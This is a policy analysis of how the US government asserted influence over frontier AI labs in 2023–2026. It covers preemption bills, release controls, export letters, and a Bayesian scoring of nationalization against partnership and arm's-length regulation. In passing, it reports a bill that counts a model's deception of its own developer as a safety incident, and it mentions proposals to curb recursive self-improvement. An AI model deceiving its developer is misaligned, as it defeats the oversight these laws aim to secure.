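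In April 2026 xAI sued to block a 2024 Colorado law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department could not cite a federal AI statute that displaced Colorado's law, so it argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to treat people differently by race and sex to avoid unequal results. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in May.

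Federal pressure can therefore change a state's law without preemption. But the Colorado law covered how businesses use AI, not how labs train frontier models, and an equal protection argument would not help much against a rule on reporting safety incidents. The intervention shows that the administration was willing to take a lab's side against a state, which is consistent both with wanting lighter regulation and with wanting to be the only government the labs answer to.

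Federal priorities changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) says the White House had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. After the announcement, proposals to preempt state laws increasingly included federal duties for the labs.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. It would have preempted state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the preemption would have covered state training requirements,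 evaluation standards and conditions on release. Conditions on release are hard to separate from rules on deployment, so courts would probably have had to decide where the boundary lay.

In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's CAISI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, they would also have had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. CAISI's technical standards would have been voluntary. Federal and state attorneys general could have asked a court to stop violations, but officials could not have blocked a model on their own.

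Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor under state regulation into a federal ceiling. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but thought the harm from its preemption outweighed the benefits of the rest.

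Seven weeks later, the two sponsors had a narrower bill ready, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate the use of AI and protect minors. The definitions also moved closer to state law. The July bill counts a model's deception of its own developer as a safety incident, as the state laws do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had noted that the June draft did not.

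More importantly, the July bill added a power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a lab's development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, but the secretary could renew the final order with new findings. The lab could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

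Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process, so Congress would be limiting the executive branch as well as the states. A commerce secretary who shared Lutnick's concerns about Fable 5 would have had to put the reasons in writing and defend them at a hearing. However, officials could still avoid this process by sending an export letter that cites a different danger, such as Chinese military intelligence getting access to the model.

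*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September Senate negotiators were working on their own draft, which would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws. Opposition to the override was growing. On September 16 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards that left states free to set stricter rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

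### The late-2026 bills

By December 4, Congress had three major frontier AI proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The table compares these bills with the two earlier ones.

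| Proposal | State frontier laws | Who checks the labs | Power over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Preempted for three years | Licensed private auditors | Court orders against violations |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Preempted on transparency, audits and incident reports | Licensed private auditors | Commerce can suspend development, deployment or internal use for limited periods |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Stronger laws stay | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models |
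| MONITOR Act | Stronger laws stay | Independent organizations | Labs need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Stronger laws stay | Government evaluators inside the labs | Commerce can block a release; CAISI can limit growth in capabilities |

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and is the least demanding of the late bills. It implies arm's-length regulation, with government power to intervene in an emergency.

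The MONITOR Act would require labs to get a license for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. In June, officials dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI separately and by different methods. Licensing under published criteria could replace this case-by-case bargaining with arm's-length regulation, but loose criteria would let it continue.

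The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of these proposals and the only bipartisan one. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. In a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law.

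Judging by precedent, putting officials inside a company is probably not the start of a takeover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and bank examiners have worked inside the largest US banks for decades, yet both industries remain private. Evaluators at an AI lab would be evidence of closer control if they could keep a copy of a model for the government to use, or if they reported to the Pentagon or an intelligence agency instead of a regulator.

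The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would affect the labs' decision rights more. CAISI could limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow, or the inputs they use to develop frontier models. A low enough limit on compute, the most obvious input, could stop a training run. No other bill in the table comes as close to giving officials lasting control over training, which is the first half of the control test for nationalization. The Act would not meet the second half, because the government would get no model to deploy. As long as the limits apply to every lab and courts can review them, the result is very strict arm's-length regulation.

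The bill's schedule could matter as much as the final rules. The commerce secretary would get the power to issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Officials could therefore stop a model before most of the bill's safety standards were in force. They might use those months to bargain with labs one at a time, and could continue doing so after the standards took effect.

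Some in the industry don't want Washington to have these powers. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than before to block a dangerous model. A lab that has lost its newest models to an export letter has an obvious reason to want tighter limits on officials, whatever its views on safety.

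Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Illinois law requires similar audits, but no federal law does. The White House deadline therefore looks more like the request OpenAI received in June than like ordinary regulation, and labs that comply because they are afraid to refuse would be moving toward partnership.

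Together, the bills are moderate evidence for arm's-length regulation. Members of both parties have written proposals based on general rules, and none of the proposals in the table would give the government a frontier model to use as it likes. But writing a bill requires very little of a legislator. All of these proposals will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to start again after Democrats take control.

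### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would lead to none of the three end states. According to Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The labs could not build the most capable systems, so they would have no decision rights over them to share with the government or lose to it.

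The bill had little chance of passing in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that, according to senators, neither it nor two other AI safety bills was moving. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), a priority for the next Congress. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could in effect impose much the same ban under the SAFE AI Act by requiring labs to keep humans meaningfully involved in AI research. The end state would then be arm's-length regulation, because a regulator would be limiting an industry that was still training frontier models.

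A full ban on AI development would fall outside the three end states only if it also applied to the Pentagon and the national laboratories, because banning only private development would amount to nationalization.

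## Scoring the record from 2023 to 2026

Between the end of 2023 and December 6, 2026, the US government gained an informal say over when frontier labs release their models, but almost none of the other powers that would point toward nationalization. Published scorecards help little in judging how much this should change the estimated odds of nationalization, partnership or arm's-length regulation. The scorecards for Aschenbrenner's essays and the *AI 2027* scenario grade predictions as right, wrong or still open, but they don't estimate how much more likely an event is on the way to one of these outcomes than to another.

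### Nine signposts and their weights

The table covers only frontier labs, so the government's stake in Intel and its seat on the board of U.S. Steel do not count. Some signposts need a narrow definition to be informative. A board seat counts if a serving official holds it. Classified compute means training a frontier model in a classified facility, because running finished models on classified networks is too common to be a useful signpost. An exclusive defense contract means that a lab sells its best model only to the government. Legal compulsion means an order to supply a model on terms the lab has rejected.

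A weak signpost is about 1.5 times as likely to appear on the way to the first end state named in its row as on the way to the other. A moderate signpost is 3 times as likely, and a strong one is 6 times as likely.

| Signpost | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 6, 2026 | Separates | Weight (this report's judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Absent | Absent | Absent | Proposed | Partnership from arm's length | Moderate |
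| Equity stakes | Absent | Absent | Absent | Proposed | Partnership from arm's length | Weak |
| Clearance mandates | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Nationalization from partnership | Strong |
| Classified compute | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Nationalization from partnership | Moderate |
| Exclusive defense contracts | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Nationalization from partnership | Moderate |
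| Legal compulsion | In force, for reports only | In force, for reports only | Used and withdrawn | Proposed (a threat, since dropped) | Partnership from arm's length | Moderate |
| Export licensing | Absent | Absent | Used and withdrawn (general rule) | Used and withdrawn (letter to one lab) | Partnership from arm's length | Moderate |
| Say over release | Absent | Absent | Absent | In force, informally | Partnership from arm's length | Moderate |
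| Preemption | Absent | Absent | Proposed | Proposed | Arm's length from partnership | Weak |

Only clearance mandates get a strong weight, because a government content to share decisions with the labs would be unlikely to accept losing so many of their researchers. Classified compute gets a moderate weight because officials could classify the weights of a model trained on it, but the lab might still be able to train an equally good model elsewhere. An exclusive defense contract also gets a moderate weight. It would make a lab dependent on a single customer, but a government pursuing partnership might also want one to keep a dangerous model off the market.

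A board seat would give a serving official early knowledge of a lab's plans but only one vote, so it is moderate evidence of partnership. Legal compulsion gets the same weight because an arm's-length government would normally buy from another lab, while a partner might compel the lab if it had no substitute. A letter requiring an export license for one lab's model is moderate evidence because it imposes a standard that the lab's competitors may never face. Government say over release is also moderate evidence, because case-by-case agreement is typical of partnership, but ordinary companies also delay products when a regulator raises a safety concern.

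Equity stakes are weak evidence because a government could share in the labs' profits under any of the three end states. Preemption is also weak evidence because Congress might override state laws under any of them, and even a ratio of 1.5 is high unless the law also creates a federal regulator.

The three signposts that separate nationalization from partnership were absent every December from 2023 to 2026. All the changes were in the other six, which mainly help distinguish partnership from arm's-length regulation.

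### Changes in the last three months

Most of the news between October and early December concerned who has a say over model releases. In October, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, President Trump announced a White House task force on AI called the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The force's 120-day clock will run out in about mid-February 2027.

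On December 3, the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals in what Semafor called a "nonbinding accord" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

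Officials and six named companies negotiated this timetable together, as partners would. The accord is a reason to keep the status of say over release at "in force, informally", even though OpenAI appeared to run the September launch of GPT-6 Astra largely on its own terms. It doesn't justify a higher status, because a lab that misses a deadline breaks no law.

Federal preemption of state AI laws stayed at "proposed". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC was still arguing at the end of November that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws, and that it had contested every federal attempt since December 2025.

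### Six groups of evidence

Multiplying the weights of all six signposts that moved would count some causes several times. The two starting points are the 34% chance of nationalization from the 2025 workshop and the 13% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave to a government project in the same year. Those forecasters already knew about Biden's reporting rule and the retired general on OpenAI's board, so only changes since early 2025 should move the estimate.

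The three end states form a rough scale of increasing government control, from arm's-length regulation through partnership to nationalization. A government that took over the labs would probably have shared in their decisions first, so evidence that favors partnership over arm's-length regulation also favors nationalization over arm's-length regulation, by the same ratio. Evidence against nationalization favors the other two equally. This is a simplification, because a government could seize a lab without partnering with it first.

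| Group | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release: export licensing and say over release | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Coercion: legal compulsion | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Ownership: equity stakes and board seats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Secure work: clearance mandates, classified compute and exclusive contracts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Congress: preemption and the bills around it | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Retreats: the withdrawn letter and the dropped threat | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
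| **Product** | **4.5** | **6.75** | **2.25** |

The June letter to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI had a common cause, and the autumn accord probably has much the same origin, so the three together get a single factor of 3. If export licensing and say over release each got a separate factor of 3, the probability of arm's-length regulation would fall from its starting value of 34% to about 6%, instead of to 16.5%.

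The coercion group covers Defense Secretary Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, the supply-chain designation that followed, and the limits on vendors in Trump's June memorandum. All three reflect the military's wish to avoid conditions set by a supplier. They get a weight of 1.5 instead of the full 3 because Hegseth never issued an order under the act, and the designation excludes a supplier instead of forcing it to deliver.

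Ownership gets no weight either way. Trump's interest in government stakes in labs is slight evidence of partnership, but months later no lab had agreed to hand over any shares. In early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed the idea, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

The absence of clearance mandates, classified training and exclusive contracts is evidence against nationalization, but it is weak so far. Suppose a fifth of the probability of a clearance mandate guessed earlier for each end state fell before December 2026. The lack of a mandate would then lower a 34% estimate by only about one point. Classified training and exclusive contracts are absent for much the same reason, so their absence would add little.

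Congress gets a factor of 1.5 for arm's-length regulation because of the general rules in its bills. Preemption alone would not have justified that factor. None of the bills has passed, so a larger factor would be hard to defend.

The last group covers the two occasions when officials held back, which a government determined to take control would have been less likely to do. The ratio of 1.5 is the earlier guess of 90% for the letter's withdrawal under partnership divided by the guess of 60% under nationalization.

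Presidential doctrine has no separate factor because much of the continuity between Biden and Trump predates the starting forecasts, and the coercion group already includes the limits on vendors.

### The combined update

Neither forecast separates partnership from arm's-length regulation, so the calculation assumes the remaining probability is split evenly between them, which gives each 33% under one forecast and 43.5% under the other. It then updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule.

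| | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Multiplied by the product | 0.34 × 4.5 = 1.53 | 0.33 × 6.75 = 2.23 | 0.33 × 2.25 = 0.74 |
| **After dividing by the total, 4.5** | **34%** | **49.5%** | **16.5%** |
| Starting point | 13% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Multiplied by the product | 0.13 × 4.5 = 0.59 | 0.435 × 6.75 = 2.94 | 0.435 × 2.25 = 0.98 |
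| **After dividing by the total, 4.5** | **13%** | **65%** | **22%** |

The probability of nationalization ends where it began. The events of 2025 and 2026 doubled its odds relative to arm's-length regulation but cut its odds relative to partnership by a third. If all three outcomes start out equally likely, the two effects cancel. The exact match is an accident of round numbers, but the effects offset each other because officials often went beyond what an arm's-length regulator would do and rarely beyond what a partner would do.

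The match depends on how the other 66% is split. If partnership started at 44% and arm's-length regulation at 22%, nationalization would fall from 34% to 31%. If those two figures were reversed, it would rise to 38%.

### Changing the two most disputed weights

The weight for release is disputable because so much of the evidence is informal. Someone who believes the White House's description of the system as voluntary might lower the weight from 3 to 1.5, while someone who thinks labs no longer feel free to refuse might raise it to 6, about what a standing veto would deserve.

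The dispute over coercion is partly about which outcomes it helps tell apart. Someone who sees the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a quarrel between a buyer and a seller would give it no weight, while someone who sees it as a rehearsal for taking control would treat it as moderate evidence for nationalization over both alternatives. Each result below lists nationalization, partnership and arm's-length regulation in that order, rounded to whole numbers.

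| Change | Starting from 34% | Starting from 13% |
|---|---|---|
| Release is weak (1.5) | 29%, 42%, 28% | 11%, 54%, 36% |
| Release is strong (6) | 37%, 54%, 9% | 15%, 73%, 12% |
| Coercion has no weight | 31%, 46%, 23% | 12%, 59%, 29% |
| Coercion favors nationalization by 3 | 58%, 28%, 14% | 28%, 48%, 24% |
| Release is weak and coercion has no weight | 26%, 37%, 37% | 9%, 45%, 45% |
| Release is strong and coercion favors nationalization by 3 | 62%, 30%, 8% | 32%, 54%, 14% |

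Doubling the weight for release adds only two or three points to nationalization, because a government that vetoes releases could be either a partner or an owner. Reinterpreting the Pentagon dispute adds 24 points in one case and 15 in the other. It is therefore more useful for people who disagree about nationalization to discuss what Hegseth's threat revealed than how voluntary the release system is.

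The Pentagon never carried out the threat and changed suppliers instead, so counting the episode as moderate evidence for nationalization seems too high.

The speed of AI progress could matter as much as any of these weights. Four participants in the workshop behind *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* argued that if a system able to speed up AI research tenfold arrived within several years, the government would probably be too slow to organize a project to build it. Faster progress would then lower the 34%, which concerns only the first such system. But it might also have the opposite effect, by alarming officials sooner and making them more willing to spend money. The participants thought a national security shock could turn tight budgets into very large ones. The table doesn't include either effect of faster progress.

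### Is soft nationalization under way?

The Cairo Review concludes that the United States is not close to formal nationalization but that soft nationalization has begun. It expects soft nationalization to advance less through legislation than through a series of crises, each giving agencies a reason to seek more influence over releases. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard similarly sees the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an "opening volley" rather than an isolated contract dispute.

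The argument has three steps:

1. Since 2023 the government has moved from requiring reports to influencing who may use new models.
2. Each dispute exposes a gap in officials' authority, and they usually respond by asking for more.
3. Officials will therefore go on to acquire power over training and a model they can use freely.

The record supports the first step, although Trump also abolished the compulsory reports. It gives some support to the second, since the task force and the bills that would let the government block models both followed the confusion over Fable 5. The third is a forecast, and the table offers almost no evidence for it. For three years, officials have taken an interest in the release of models and their permitted uses without acquiring a general power over training.

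Even Kalash, who says that nationalization has already begun, thinks it unlikely that most democracies will seize their AI companies. The claim that nationalization has begun is true on Kalash's broad definition, but it is compatible with any of the three end states.

Loose claims of this kind can have consequences abroad. The Cairo Review reports that some Chinese analysts already take the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. The workshop paper warns that overconfident claims about a US government project could become self-fulfilling if they led other countries to start their own projects.

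### Access without control

The Cairo Review also describes Trump's June executive order as creating "state access without formal state control". On this view, officials want to see new models early, test them and use the best ones for their own work, while the labs continue to run themselves.

This fits most of what happened after the order, such as Anthropic's promise of early access for government testers. Another example came in early December, when the NSA called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hashim and colleagues. The agency was responding to information from private companies even though it has some of the world's best code breakers.

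"Without control" goes too far, though. Officials controlled release in June, although for less than three weeks, and they left training alone. Supporters of this reading could answer that the word "formal" allows for this, since officials had no settled power to approve releases. That distinction may matter little to a lab waiting to hear which of its customers the White House will accept.

With that correction, access without control becomes a fair description of partnership.

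### Improvised and reversible

Trump's officials have changed course often enough to raise doubts that they have a plan for the labs. The White House pulled back its executive order on frontier models in late May and issued a modified version in June. The Commerce Department published a page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined its voluntary testing program, but soon took the page down. The Cairo Review reports both episodes and describes the response to Fable 5 as improvised too.

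Two signposts in the table have entries marked "used and withdrawn", and the strongest current signpost rests on a non-binding accord. A new president could abolish the task force in a day, and some workshop participants noted that the 2028 and 2032 presidential elections make any forecast less certain.

But improvised arrangements can last. The Super Intelligence Force began as an announcement after a meeting, and within about two months it had a charter, goals and deadlines. By January the labs should have auditors under contract and standards to audit against. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, its licensing system would be much harder to reverse than an accord.

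"Improvised" therefore describes how the government gained its say over releases better than it predicts whether the government will keep that say. The December 31 deadline offers an early test. If a lab missed it and officials did nothing, the accord would look like another passing initiative, but if they responded by sending an export letter or ending a contract, the "nonbinding" accord would be largely binding in practice.

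### Are the firms capturing the state?

Some critics think the labs influence the government, rather than the reverse. Capture happens when an industry gets the government to serve its interests under the name of regulation or partnership. The R Street Institute expects labs that win official protection to use it to keep out competitors. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled US airline routes and prices. President Carter chose the economist Alfred Kahn to help fix the board's problems, but Kahn decided that the board was so captured that the only effective remedy was to abolish it.

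Ackerman is on the opposite political side and wants the companies expropriated, but also sees them embedding themselves in the security state. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman attacks Anthropic's view of when regulators should block a model, which Ackerman says would allow up to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

There is evidence that AI labs have at least attempted capture. OpenAI proposed that the government take a stake in it and its competitors while the White House was deciding how widely OpenAI could release a model. Anthropic circulated a draft of a federal AI law. Hashim notes that Anthropic has long justified building frontier models partly by saying it would gain influence in Washington, and argues that the draft could shut out stronger regulation later. Company leaders also helped set the December deadlines for their companies' audits.

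The government's treatment of Anthropic is the most obvious objection to the idea that AI companies have captured it. That treatment rules out capture by the industry as a whole, but not by some of its members, because a government captured by the whole industry would hardly blacklist a leading lab and then shut down its newest products. Anthropic's competitors gained from the blacklisting by taking over its classified work, although no public evidence shows that they caused it. Amazon reportedly took the Fable 5 problem to officials even though, as an investor in Anthropic, it had an incentive to protect the company.

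Cooperation is also hard to interpret, because labs with different motives could sign the same agreement. Workshop participants suggested that a lab might willingly work with the government to get funding, legal protection or more say over safety precautions, or because it feared harsher measures if it refused.

The scoring cannot establish whether the labs have captured the government, because the government can formally hold a decision right while officials use it as the labs wish. Capture could occur under partnership or arm's-length regulation, and even a nationalized lab might be run for its managers' benefit. Disputes are more revealing than agreements because they show who gives way. In 2026 the government got its way over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, while Anthropic kept its two prohibitions but lost the Pentagon's business. Those outcomes suggest that the labs have influence in Washington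 but have not captured it. The evidence of capture would be more convincing if an auditor found a model unsafe and the White House let the lab release it anyway.
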